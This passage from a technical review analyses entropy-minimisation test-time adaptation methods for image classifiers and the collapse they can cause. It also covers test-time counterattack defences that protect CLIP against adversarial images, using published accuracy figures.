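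$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ent}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(x_i).$$

It then takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower this average, and leaves all other weights alone. The new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ carry over to the next batch. (They also carry over to the next user, which gives an attacker a way to poison the model.)

It isn't obvious why this should make any answer more accurate. With two classes, let $d$ be the difference between the logits and $p$ the probability of the first class. Then

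$$\frac{dH}{dd}=-d\,p(1-p),$$

so lowering the entropy widens the gap in whichever direction it already points. The push is strongest when the top class has a probability of about 0.82. It disappears if the model is completely undecided or completely certain. For a single image considered alone, this only entrenches the current answer.

Any benefit must come from all images sharing the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Suppose fog has weakened a channel that the network needs. Raising that channel's $\gamma$ makes many correct answers more confident, and the same change can correct some uncertain wrong answers. This is plausible under mild shift, where most answers are already right. If most are wrong, the shared change is more likely to favor the wrong classes.

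Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, measured how much each part of TENT contributes. They tested an ordinary network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures in ten classes with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. Averaged over the 75 conditions, TENT raised accuracy by 13.29 percentage points. Recomputing the means and variances alone, without changing $\gamma$ or $\beta$ or using an entropy loss, raised it by 12.17 points.

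Most of the gain that seems to come from entropy minimisation in this test therefore comes from better normalisation. At the lowest severity, entropy minimisation added 0.5 points to the 90.4% that recomputing had reached, and at the highest it added 1.9 points to 79.6%. Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that the ranking among the adaptation methods isn't firmly established, because the confidence intervals for their gains overlap.

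TENT lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions, all of them mild corruptions on which the original model was right at least 90% of the time. The losses were small. On slightly brightened pictures, TENT lost 1.14 points and recomputing alone lost 0.79.

### How the objective leads to collapse

A model that answers "cat" to every input with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so it minimizes the loss. Adaptation can move a model towards this solution until it gives nearly every input the same answer, a failure called *collapse*.

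A model can easily lower entropy by inflating its logits, as in the example of (2, 0) and (6, 0). *ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logits grew rapidly when a network used TENT to adapt to photographs with heavy artificial snow. Inflation doesn't change any answers by itself, but it lowers the loss without the model having learned anything. It also makes confidence useless for any other purpose, such as flagging doubtful cases.

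A model can also lower its entropy by favouring one class. For example, if the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 2, 1 and −1 on three pictures, the model answers cat, cat and dog, with an average entropy of 0.51. Adding 4 to every cat logit changes the gaps to 6, 5 and 3 and lowers the average entropy to 0.08, but the model now mislabels the dog as a cat. The same experiment by Chen and colleagues also showed this pattern, with the logits of different images increasingly pointing in one common direction.

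In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked the size of the gradient while adapting a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-C, which applies the 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs. With Gaussian noise of severity 3, the gradient stayed in a stable range and adaptation worked. With severity 5, it rose sharply and then fell to almost zero, while the model collapsed to predicting one class for every image. Because the gradient is then so small, further training on the same loss will hardly move the model out of the collapsed state.

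Niu and colleagues also found an early warning of collapse that needs no labels. If a batch contains many classes, the average of its embeddings should not resemble any one class, and the model's prediction for it should be close to uniform. They define *inequity* as $\ln C$, the maximum entropy for $C$ classes, minus the entropy of that prediction. Inequity grew at an accelerating rate during early adaptation in the run that collapsed, but remained stable in the successful run.

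### Compressed features in CLIP

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, trace the bias towards one class in CLIP and similar models to the image embeddings. Corruption makes the embeddings of different images more alike. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between two images' embeddings was 0.79 for clean images and 0.92 with heavy Gaussian noise. If all image embeddings point in nearly the same direction, they also tend to be closest to the same class sentence.

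Their Proposition 1 makes this precise. Suppose all embeddings, scaled to length one, lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one direction, and let $k^*$ be the class whose sentence is closest to it, with a lead of $\rho$ over the runner-up. If $\rho>2\varepsilon$, the average probability of $k^*$ over the batch satisfies

$$\bar p_{k^*}\;\ge\;1-(K-1)\,e^{-(\rho-2\varepsilon)/\tau},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ the model's temperature. Each image can shift any cosine by at most $\varepsilon$, so $k^*$ keeps a lead of at least $\rho-2\varepsilon$, and the softmax turns that lead into the exponential term.

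Proposition 2 concerns what entropy minimisation does next. If every image in the batch ranks $k^*$ first, then

$$\bar p_{k^*}\ge e^{-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ent}}}.$$

This follows because a prediction's entropy $H$ is at least $-\ln$ of its top probability, and the average of $e^{-H}$ is at least $e^{-\bar{H}}$, where $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy. Once training has lowered the average entropy to 0.1, class $k^*$ must have at least 90% of the probability.

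The condition in both propositions is extreme, though. If a model ranked the same class first for every image, its accuracy on ten equally common classes would be 10%. CLIP's accuracy on the noisy images before adaptation was about 45%, so the propositions describe the end of a collapse better than its beginning. The evidence for the beginning is empirical. On the CIFAR-10-C corruptions where TENT made CLIP collapse, CLIP assigned 80% of the images to one class on average, and its accuracy fell from 43.7% to 23.1%.

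With CLIP on CIFAR-10-C, TENT raised mean accuracy over all corruptions slightly, from 61.2% without adaptation to 62.0%. This average nearly hides an 8-point gain on weather corruptions and a 21-point loss on noise.

### Filtering and sharpness-aware updates

One remedy is to train only on predictions that are likely to be right. EATA, a successor of TENT, and SAR, by Niu and colleagues, skip every input whose prediction has entropy above $0.4\ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes the threshold is 2.76 nats, which is rather lenient, since a prediction split evenly among 15 classes still passes. DeYO also shuffles patches of the image and keeps the image only if this lowers the probability of the predicted class, on the theory that a good prediction should depend on the object's shape.

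These filters still let many errors through. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared DeYO's selections with the true labels. DeYO selected about 14% of the test images, and the model's predictions were right for only 60–70% of those. On PACS, a dataset that mixes photographs with other styles such as sketches, it selected 28% of the images, and the predictions were right for just over half of them (15% of the dataset). Each misclassified image that is selected trains the model towards a wrong class.

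A filter can also be too strict. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that EATA's accuracy differed from that of recomputing the means and variances by only 0.09 points on average, and they suggest that reliability filtering leaves too little to adapt on. EATA's other filter, which drops redundant images, seems a more likely cause. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's version, it drops any image whose predicted probabilities have a cosine similarity above 0.05 with a running average. With ten classes, once that average is spread evenly across them, every possible prediction has a similarity of at least 0.32 with it, so the filter drops practically every image. With 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.03, and the same threshold makes sense.

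SAR accepts that some bad inputs will pass, and tries to limit the damage they do. It first finds the small change to the trainable weights $\theta$ that would raise the entropy most,

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta H}{\|\nabla_\theta H\|_2},$$

where $\rho$ is now the size of the change. It computes the gradient at $\theta+\hat\epsilon$ and applies it to the original $\theta$. This steers the weights towards flat regions of the loss, where a misleading update makes less difference. SAR also resets the weights if the running average of the entropy becomes abnormally low. This is a nice reversal, because the quantity that the method is trying to minimise doubles as the alarm. The reset was needed only three times in all their experiments with SAR.

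A later version, SAR², adds penalties for inequity and for correlations between embedding dimensions. The table shows average accuracies from Niu and colleagues on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), both without batch normalisation, on images that arrived sorted by class, one at a time, or with all 15 corruptions mixed.

| | ResNet-50, sorted | ResNet-50, single | ResNet-50, mixed | ViT, sorted | ViT, single | ViT, mixed |
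|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| TENT | 22.0% | 21.5% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 16.5% |
| SAR | 37.2% | 34.5% | 38.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% | 57.1% |
| DeYO | 43.9% | 44.4% | 38.6% | 62.3% | 64.4% | 59.4% |
| SAR² | 51.7% | 53.8% | 43.3% | 64.6% | 67.4% | 61.2% |

TENT did worse than the unadapted model in four of the six columns, and the later methods did better in all six. The columns are averages, though, and DeYO still did worse than the unadapted ResNet-50 on some corruptions. Long streams are also harder. When the ResNet-50 adapted to one corruption after another without a reset, again with images sorted by class, SAR reached 27.4% accuracy, below the unadapted model's 30.6%, and SAR² reached 49.3%.

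### Anti-collapse terms

Filters leave the objective itself unchanged, so a collapsed model remains an optimum. ZeroSiam and CAMA change the loss.

ZeroSiam inserts a small linear layer $h$ between the encoder and the classifier. The model now makes two predictions from the same embedding, $p^o$ with the extra layer and $p^r$ without it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=H(p^o)+\alpha\,D(p^o\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}[p^r]).$$

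$D$ measures how far apart the two predictions are, and sg (stop-gradient) means training treats $p^r$ as fixed. The layer $h$ starts as the identity. Chen and colleagues argue that shortcuts such as favouring one class are so simple that $h$ learns them first. Learning them pulls $p^o$ away from $p^r$, and the second term penalises the difference.

They claim that this rules out collapsed solutions as valid minima, which seems too strong. If both predictions put all their probability on the same class, both terms are zero. The protection must come from how training proceeds, and their convergence theorem does rely on additional assumptions. But the method works well in their experiments. With images sorted by class, the average accuracy over five models was 29.0% without adaptation, 30.9% with TENT, 38.8% with SAR, 43.1% with DeYO and 52.9% with ZeroSiam. With all corruptions mixed, ZeroSiam's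 lead was much smaller, at 44.2% against 42.9% for the next best method.

A stress test of ZeroSiam and TENT used only images that the original model had misclassified for adaptation, then measured accuracy on all images. ZeroSiam still raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 52.0%, whereas TENT lowered it to 21.7%. ZeroSiam's gain is hard to explain if adaptation works simply by reinforcing right answers. The first few updates may have corrected some of the original model's mistakes, which could partly explain the gain.

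Chen and colleagues also applied the method to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, by minimising the entropy of its predicted tokens on mathematics problems. This differs from entropy over the meanings of several sampled answers. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 24.6% to 28.6%, compared with 25.4% for TENT. The largest gain was on AIME24, from 3.3% to 13.3%, but it has only 30 problems, so the model solved four instead of one.

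CAMA adds a requirement on the batch as a whole. Its loss is equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ent}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar{\mathbf p}\,\|\,\boldsymbol\pi),$$

where $\bar{\mathbf p}$ is the average prediction in the batch, $\boldsymbol\pi$ an estimate of how common each class is, and KL a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A batch in which every answer is "cat" now has a high loss, unless $\boldsymbol\pi$ also consists almost entirely of cats. CAMA estimates $\boldsymbol\pi$ from the first few batches, using only the order in which the model ranks the classes, because corruption distorts the ranks less than the probabilities.

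Kang and Guo prove that even if all predictions in a batch are the same, the best solution for $\lambda>1$ gives every class some probability. CAMA sets $\lambda$ automatically and allows it to be exactly 1, where this guarantee does not hold. On CIFAR-10-C with CLIP, CAMA reached 79.5%, compared with 73.9% for the best earlier method. It came first in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

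Replacing CAMA's estimate $\boldsymbol\pi$ with the true class shares improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by less than 0.1 points. This was an easy test of the estimate, because all classes are equally common in CIFAR-10-C and CAMA pulls its estimate towards equal shares. Kang and Guo acknowledge that the method needs a memory buffer when images of the same class tend to arrive together. In effect, CAMA replaces some of the missing label information with an assumption about the class mix, so how well it works depends on how well that assumption holds.

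### Equal entropy and unequal accuracy

Even when a method avoids collapse, lower entropy doesn't necessarily go with higher accuracy. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO five times on images with heavy zoom blur, one image at a time, changing only the random seed. The final entropies were almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The most accurate run had an entropy of 0.247. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%, and the run with the highest entropy was the least accurate.

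None of these runs looks like a collapse. All five probably improved on the unadapted model, since Niu and colleagues report accuracies of 25% and 27% under zoom blur for unadapted models of the two types that Shamsi and colleagues use on such photographs. But the entropy does not reflect the 12-point difference in accuracy, so someone who had run all five would have no reason to prefer the best one. This is the identification problem again, with five models instead of two worlds. A few true labels could separate the best run from the worst, and some methods collect labels during adaptation.

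The spread was measured with only five seeds, one method and one corruption, and it may well be smaller with larger batches. Shamsi and colleagues address this by keeping several sets of normalisation parameters, pushing them apart during adaptation and averaging their predictions. Keeping several sets was enough on its own to gain 2.2 points over DeYO on a vision transformer with single images. Averaging reduces the risk of ending up with the worst run but doesn't identify the best one.

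### When TENT collapses and when it doesn't

Guha Majumdar and Saha saw none of this instability. They ran TENT without a reset through 256 consecutive batches of severely corrupted CIFAR-10-C images, and the type of corruption changed every 32 batches. Accuracy didn't drift downwards. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, accuracy was 76.4%, 2 points higher than the first time.

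The length of the stream doesn't explain the contrast with Kang and Guo's results, which come from the same benchmark at the same severity. They reset the model before each corruption, so each run had only 10,000 images in batches of 200, and TENT made CLIP collapse on noisy pictures within 50 updates.

The models differ more. In the network of Guha Majumdar and Saha, recomputing the means and variances already brings accuracy on Gaussian noise to 72%, so the entropy loss starts from mostly correct answers. The standard CLIP model uses layer normalisation, which doesn't rely on batch statistics, so it gets no such boost and starts from about 45% on noise. This may be part of why TENT collapsed on the standard model, but I doubt it is most of the explanation, because TENT also collapsed on two versions of CLIP that do have batch normalisation, and on EVA-CLIP under corruptions where the unadapted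 model was right 74% of the time. Of the seven models that Kang and Guo tested, only MetaCLIP didn't collapse. They didn't retune any method for each model, so update steps that were too large may have caused some of the collapses.

Batch normalisation also helps only if the batches are representative. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested under favourable conditions, with large batches, one corruption at a time and only ten classes. Niu and colleagues applied TENT to a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation under much harder conditions. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 18.0% to 2.1% when the images arrived sorted by class, and to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, when they arrived one at a time.

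A model's owner can watch for collapse without labels by tracking the share of predictions that go to the model's most frequent answer. Kang and Guo count a model as collapsed when this share exceeds one half. But when the inputs arrive sorted by class, a model that gets everything right also repeats the same answer, so the owner can't tell it from a collapsed model from this share alone.

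## Embedding consistency under small changes to the input

A classifier's confidence is available after a single run. To check embedding consistency, the defender runs the image encoder $f$ at least twice, on the image $x$ and on a copy with some random noise $n$, and measures how far the embedding moves. *Embedding drift* is this distance divided by the length of the original embedding:

$$\tau=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

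Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, and the class sentence for "cat" points along the first axis and the one for "dog" along the second. CLIP compares directions, so it classifies an image with the embedding (4, 3), which has a length of 5, as a cat. If noise moves the embedding to (2.8, 3.9), a distance of 1.5, then $\tau$ is 1.5/5 = 0.3 and the answer changes to "dog". Moving it to (5.2, 3.9) also gives a $\tau$ of 0.3, but the direction stays the same, so the answer does too.

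The formula for drift doesn't include the true label or the class sentences, so drift measures neither whether the answer is correct nor whether it is stable. Defences that use drift rely on the hypothesis that an attacked image lies in an unusual part of the embedding space and responds unusually to noise.

### The test-time counterattack

Xing and colleagues built their defence of CLIP, the test-time counterattack (TTC), on this hypothesis. It processes an image in four steps:

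1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to each pixel value and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is 0.2 or more, stop and classify the noisy image.
3. If $\tau$ is below 0.2, treat the image as attacked. Starting from the noise, take a few PGD steps that increase the distance from the image's own embedding, $\delta^{i}=\Pi\big(\delta^{i-1}+\alpha\nabla_\delta\|f(x+\delta^{i-1})-f(x)\|\big)$, and keep every pixel change within 4/255.
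4. Average the perturbations from all steps, giving each one $e^2$ times the weight of the one before. Add the average to the image and classify the result.

With two PGD steps, the last perturbation has 87% of the weight. The noise is also needed as a starting point, because at the image itself the distance is zero and there is no gradient to follow.

Under weak noise, the embedding of an attacked image can move less than that of a clean one, which Xing and colleagues call *false stability*. This is the reason for flagging the images whose embeddings move least.

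Nothing in the third step steers the embedding towards the right class. Suppose an attacker has moved a cat image's embedding to (3, 4), so that CLIP classifies it as "dog". The points (5, 4), (3, 6) and (4.2, 5.6) are all 2 away from (3, 4), so they are equally good solutions for the counterattack. At (5, 4), the classification returns to "cat". At (3, 6), it is "dog" by a wider margin. At (4.2, 5.6), it is still "dog", because that point lies in the same direction from the origin as (3, 4).

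The push can still work because the attack changed each pixel value by only a few steps, so the photograph retains nearly everything that made it look like a cat. If the wrong answer depends on a narrow region of the embedding space, then moving out of that region in any of many directions may let the picture's ordinary content determine the answer again. Xing and colleagues have a similar intuition and describe the attacked image as trapped in a "toxic surrounding".

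In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran TTC without its threshold, so that it counterattacked every image, on eight datasets with a larger version of CLIP. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 0.01% to 70.9%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 21.3%. Moving away from the current embedding helps if the current answer is wrong but usually does harm if it is right, so TTC's results depend almost entirely on the threshold that decides which images to counterattack.

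### Results of TTC

In Xing and colleagues' main tests, the attacker doesn't know about the defence and computes the attack against plain CLIP. They also describe an attack that accounts for the counterattack, and acknowledge that it may break the defence. Under ten steps of PGD with $\varepsilon=1/255$, TTC raised average robust accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17%, and clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. At 4/255, with five counterattack steps instead of two, robust accuracy rose from 0.09% to 20.63%, and clean accuracy fell to 55.99%.

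The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table shows four of them for the smaller attack.

| | Clean, CLIP | Clean, TTC | Attacked, CLIP | Attacked, TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 96.40% | 95.85% | 11.0% | 76.70% |
| ImageNet | 59.69% | 49.39% | 1.15% | 38.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.12% | 81.18% | 0.74% | 28.75% |
| PCAM | 52.02% | 52.73% | 0.08% | 52.85% |

On ImageNet, TTC lowered clean accuracy by 10 points, and by 26 with five steps. PCAM consists of tissue images with two classes, tumour and no tumour, and CLIP's clean accuracy of 52% is about what guessing would achieve. The attack made nearly every answer wrong, and TTC only brought accuracy back to the level of guessing. This gain is therefore not a real success, although it is one of the largest and contributes 3.3 of the 36.5 points by which average robust accuracy rose.

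Some simpler defences did much worse. Adding random noise of up to 4/255, without a counterattack, gave a robust accuracy of 3.86%. Averaging CLIP's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of the image reached 33.28% with no loss of clean accuracy, but its results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 4 points.

Xing and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 by looking at clean images, and then tested others at $\varepsilon=1/255$:

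| Threshold | Clean, average | Attacked, average | Attacked, CIFAR-10 | Attacked, Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 61.46% | 18.14% | 2.15% | 32.35% |
| 0.15 | 61.00% | 31.84% | 7.62% | 52.77% |
| 0.20 | 59.75% | 39.17% | 28.75% | 57.87% |
| 0.25 | 57.31% | 42.62% | 44.20% | 58.93% |
| 0.30 | 54.18% | 43.89% | 50.10% | 59.12% |
| 0.40 | 47.75% | 44.52% | 52.36% | 59.25% |

A higher threshold catches more attacked images but also damages more clean ones. The best value depends on the dataset. A threshold of 0.2 gets nearly all of the available benefit on Oxford Pets but about half on CIFAR-10, where many attacked images have a drift above 0.2 and so don't trigger the counterattack.

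The counterattack seems to be applied to almost no clean CIFAR-10 images, since accuracy on them is exactly the same with TTC as with random noise alone. A higher threshold might therefore have done little harm on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, noise alone lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point, so the counterattack must have been applied to many clean images even at a threshold of 0.2.

### Whether attacked images move less or more

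According to Xing and colleagues, earlier work by Wu and colleagues found that attacked images were more sensitive to small noise than clean ones, which is the opposite of false stability. The defence by Wu and colleagues runs on adversarially trained classifiers, whereas TTC runs mainly on ordinary CLIP. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

Xing and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for their finding. For weak noise, the encoder is approximately linear, so

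$$\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|\approx\|J(x)\,n\|,$$

where the matrix $J(x)$ contains the sensitivity of every embedding coordinate to every pixel value. PGD moves the image in the direction in which the loss rises most steeply. Random noise spreads over all directions, more than 100,000 of them, and has only a tiny component in that one. They conclude that noise moves the attacked image little.

This doesn't quite follow, because noise added to the clean image also has only a tiny component in that direction. If the noise values are independent and have variance $s^2$, the average squared distance is $s^2$ times the sum of the squares of all entries in $J$. An attacked image therefore drifts less than a clean one only if its total sensitivity, over all directions, is lower, and the argument doesn't show this. The evidence for false stability comes from the measurements Xing and colleagues made on 100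 random images from each dataset.

Noise strength may explain the disagreement. When Xing and colleagues made the noise stronger, the drift of attacked images rose disproportionately. Malik, Naseer and Khan investigated this systematically and found that, on average, attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones under weak noise but much more under strong noise. The reversal appeared with uniform and Gaussian noise, with changes of colour and geometry, and for attacks of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

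Their explanation is that an attack places the embedding in a small, isolated region. Weak noise leaves it there, but strong noise pushes it out, often back towards where clean images lie. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every image, with no counterattack, raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 60.5%, which supports the claim about strong noise quite directly. Xing and colleagues saw almost no benefit from random noise, probably because theirs was much weaker.

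A fixed threshold on drift therefore works only for a particular strength of noise. Suppose that under weak noise, clean images have a drift of 0.25 and attacked images have a drift of 0.15. The defender should then flag images below 0.2. If the drifts under strong noise are 0.7 for clean images and 1.1 for attacked ones, that rule would flag nothing, and the defender should instead flag images above 0.9. If both kinds of image have a drift of 0.5 under medium noise, no threshold can separate them.

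The defender controls the noise, but the curves also depend on the encoder, the type of image and the attack. Real drift values also vary around these averages, so even a well-placed threshold misclassifies some inputs.

Low drift can also have a harmless cause. Xing and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning reduces the drift of clean images by orders of magnitude, so they compute $\tau$ with the original encoder even when they defend a fine-tuned one. TTC added only 2 to 2.5 points of robust accuracy to two fine-tuned models, but 13.85 points to a third, FARE, whose encoder had remained more sensitive.

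Malik, Naseer and Khan found no useful difference in drift between clean and attacked images for FARE or another adversarially trained version of CLIP. The signal seems to depend on the fragility that adversarial training removes.

### Gating on strong noise

Malik, Naseer and Khan use the reversal to decide which images to defend. They add uniform noise of up to 24/255 and measure the drift. If it *exceeds* 0.85, they apply an existing defence; otherwise, CLIP classifies the original image. They don't divide the drift by $\|f(x)\|$, so 0.85 isn't comparable with TTC's 0.2. The check adds one run of the encoder.

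They tested it with 100-step PGD at 4/255, again on eight datasets. Every row of the table except the first uses the same counterattack.

| | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without defence | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| Counterattack on every image | 21.3% | 70.9% |
| Counterattack if weak-noise drift is low (TTC) | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Counterattack if strong-noise drift is high | 73.2% | 69.6% |

Changing only the gate recovered 11.5 of the 14.4 points of clean accuracy that TTC had lost, with almost no loss of robustness. The new gate left 90% of clean images unchanged, which also reduces computing time.

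The noise strength and threshold were chosen using true labels, to maximise the average of clean and robust accuracy on the same eight datasets. But the gate also raised the average of TTC's clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet and four of its variants, from 56.1% to 66.2%.

### Counterattacks from several views

TTC measures drift around the attacked image and pushes away from that image's embedding, so it relies on a single corrupted reference point. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) proposes MAC, which adds a second view of the image. MAC rotates the image by up to 5°, shifts it by up to 4% and rescales it by up to 8%, and may also blur it, add noise or change its colours. It then computes a counterattack for both views, with four PGD steps and a limit of 8/255.

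To decide how much of each counterattack to apply, MAC alters each view once more and measures how far its embedding moves, relative to its length. This distance $d$ is a kind of drift, but with a mix of small image changes instead of pure noise. On ImageNet, its average grew steadily with the size of the attack. MAC multiplies the counterattack by

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-0.7)/0.01}},$$

adds the result to the view, and averages the class scores of the two views. A high drift therefore triggers the counterattack in MAC, whereas a low drift triggers it in TTC.

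Kim and Um's soft weighting is nearly all-or-nothing. The weight rises from 5% at a drift of 0.67 to 95% at 0.73, so only images within this narrow range receive a partial counterattack.

MAC reached an average robust accuracy of 45.2% on ten datasets under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, compared with 6.8% for TTC. MAC's clean accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as undefended CLIP's 58.9%.

MAC's lead over TTC is probably exaggerated. Kim and Um ran TTC with its default settings, although Xing and colleagues use more counterattack steps against an attack of this size. On five other datasets, Kim and Um followed Xing and colleagues' ten-step test, and the TTC results match those of the five-step version. MAC still led clearly in that comparison, with 36.8% to TTC's 23.9%.

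MAC's main weakness, which Kim and Um acknowledge, is that it depends on which augmentations (small image changes) produce the views. They used the same simple ones throughout, and note that medical and satellite images may need different ones. MAC's robust accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, was only 11.4%.

The choice of augmentations brings in knowledge about labels, even though MAC never uses the label of the image it is given. A slight change of colour doesn't change a dog's breed, but it could matter in a tissue sample where the diagnosis depends on the stain.

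### Prompt tuning across views

Agreement between views can also guide changes to CLIP's text input. Test-time prompt tuning replaces the fixed words around the class name, such as "a photo of a", with adjustable vectors. For each new image, it produces many augmented views and adjusts the vectors to lower the entropy of the predictions. The objective is similar to TENT's, but the weights of both encoders stay fixed.

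R-TPT, a version of TPT designed to resist attacks, lowers the entropy of each view separately. It then averages the views' predictions, giving less weight to views that seem unreliable. TAPT also adapts the prompt to each image, and needs values computed in advance for a particular encoder.

Kim and Um compared the cost of these methods on the same ten datasets and under the same 100-step attack:

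| | Clean | Attacked | Seconds per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58.9% | 0.0% | 0.06 | 0.18 GB |
| TTC | 56.6% | 6.8% | 0.08 | 0.25 GB |
| MAC | 58.7% | 45.2% | 0.14 | 0.27 GB |
| R-TPT | 59.3% | 37.5% | 6.73 | 1.89 GB |
| TAPT | 60.4% | 12.3% | 3.57 | 8.87 GB |

Prompt tuning didn't reduce clean accuracy, but R-TPT took 48 times as long as MAC. Part of the difference comes from batching, since TTC and MAC process many images at once, while the prompt-tuning methods process each image separately. MTA, which combines up to 127 views without tuning anything, was about as slow as R-TPT. The TAPT results aren't fully comparable, because Kim and Um had to use a different CLIP encoder for that method.

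The tuning itself may contribute very little to robustness. When Malik, Naseer and Khan tested the parts of R-TPT on their eight datasets, nearly all the benefit came from combining the views. Averaging the views' predictions gave a robust accuracy of 55.1%, and weighting the views by reliability raised it to 61.6%. Adding the prompt tuning raised it only to 61.9%.

They then placed a counterattack with their strong-noise gate in front of R-TPT. Robust accuracy rose to 72.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.1%. Evidently, a counterattack can correct the predictions for many attacked images that combining views alone leaves misclassified.

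### Comparing weak and strong noise

If attacked images drift little under weak noise and a lot under strong noise, the *increase* between the two should be more informative than either value alone. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, use this increase as their signal:

$$\tau_{\mathrm{FPT}}=\frac{\|f(x+n_{32})-f(x)\|-\|f(x+n_{4})-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|},$$

where $n_4$ and $n_{32}$ are random noise of strength 4/255 and 32/255. Above a threshold, the image receives a full counterattack that pushes it away from its own embedding, as in TTC. Below the threshold, the counterattack shrinks exponentially. At 0.1 below, 37% of it remains, and at 0.3 below, 5%.

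There is an exception for attacked images that fall below the threshold. Deng and colleagues observed that strong attacks shorten an image's embedding and that a counterattack restores its length, whereas a clean image's embedding hardly changes in length. FPT-Noise therefore applies the counterattack in full if it lengthens the embedding enough.

Deng and colleagues report that FPT-Noise raised average robust accuracy on 16 datasets from 0.07% to 56.86% under AutoAttack at 1/255. They report a loss of clean accuracy of 1.1 points in the abstract and 0.77 in the introduction. The last step of FPT-Noise averages predictions over transformed copies of the image, which probably accounts for a good part of the gain, since flips and crops alone brought CLIP to 33% in the PGD tests of Xing and colleagues.

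Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, use the comparison for a second purpose, to decide how *strongly* to correct an image. They add Gaussian noise at two strengths, measure the drifts $d_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $d_{\mathrm{high}}$, and compute the relative increase

$$r=\frac{d_{\mathrm{high}}-d_{\mathrm{low}}}{d_{\mathrm{low}}}.$$

Neither drift reliably separated clean images from weak and strong attacks, but $r$ generally rose with the size of the attack.

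Their correction builds on AOM, an earlier method that averages the embeddings of several noisy copies. The average, called the anchor $a$, gives the correction a direction, which TTC's objective lacks. The new embedding is

$$f(x)+\alpha\,(a-f(x)).$$

With $\alpha=1$ the point is the anchor, and with $\alpha=2$ it is twice as far from the attacked embedding in the same direction. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the attacked cat is at (3, 4) and the anchor, the average of its noisy copies, is at (3.5, 3.7). The anchor is still closer to "dog", but the point for $\alpha=2$ is (4, 3.4), which gives the answer "cat".

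AOM makes the noisy copies with the same noise strength for every image. ReACT-CLIP sets the strength to $0.03+0.042\,r$. For example, an image with drifts of 0.20 and 0.28 has $r=0.4$ and gets noise of strength 0.047, while one with drifts of 0.15 and 0.45 has $r=2$ and gets 0.114. To find the two constants, Malik, Aremu and colleagues attacked images from Caltech256 at four attack strengths and looked for the noise strength that gave the highest accuracy at each. Measuring accuracy requires true labels. Caltech256 is also one of the 12 datasets in their main test.

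The table shows average accuracy on those 12 datasets under ten-step PGD.

| | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 66.52% | 3.40% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| TTC | 62.57% | 32.35% | 23.31% | 9.74% | 5.52% |
| MAC | 66.14% | 23.72% | 33.29% | 18.98% | 8.75% |
| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 30.83% | 13.33% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |

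MAC did better than TTC at 4/255 and above but 9 points worse at 1/255. This may be because a weak attack moves too few images past the threshold of 0.7, and MAC barely corrects the rest. That would also explain why MAC did better at 4/255 than at 1/255. AOM resists small attacks well, but it corrects every image and loses 16 points of clean accuracy.

ReACT-CLIP's robust accuracy stays near 60% at every attack size, while the other methods in the table fall below 14% at 16/255. Malik, Aremu and colleagues attribute this to the adjustable noise strength. When they replaced a fixed strength with the adjustable one, robust accuracy at 16/255 rose from 10.6% to 60.5%. But the figures for the fixed version are identical to those of Defend-CLIP, another defence in their comparison. Defend-CLIP uses $\alpha=1.2$ and ReACT-CLIP uses $\alpha=2$. If the two versions also differed in $\alpha$, some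 of the gain may come from moving the embedding further. The attacker in these tests, as in those of TTC, doesn't know that the defence exists.

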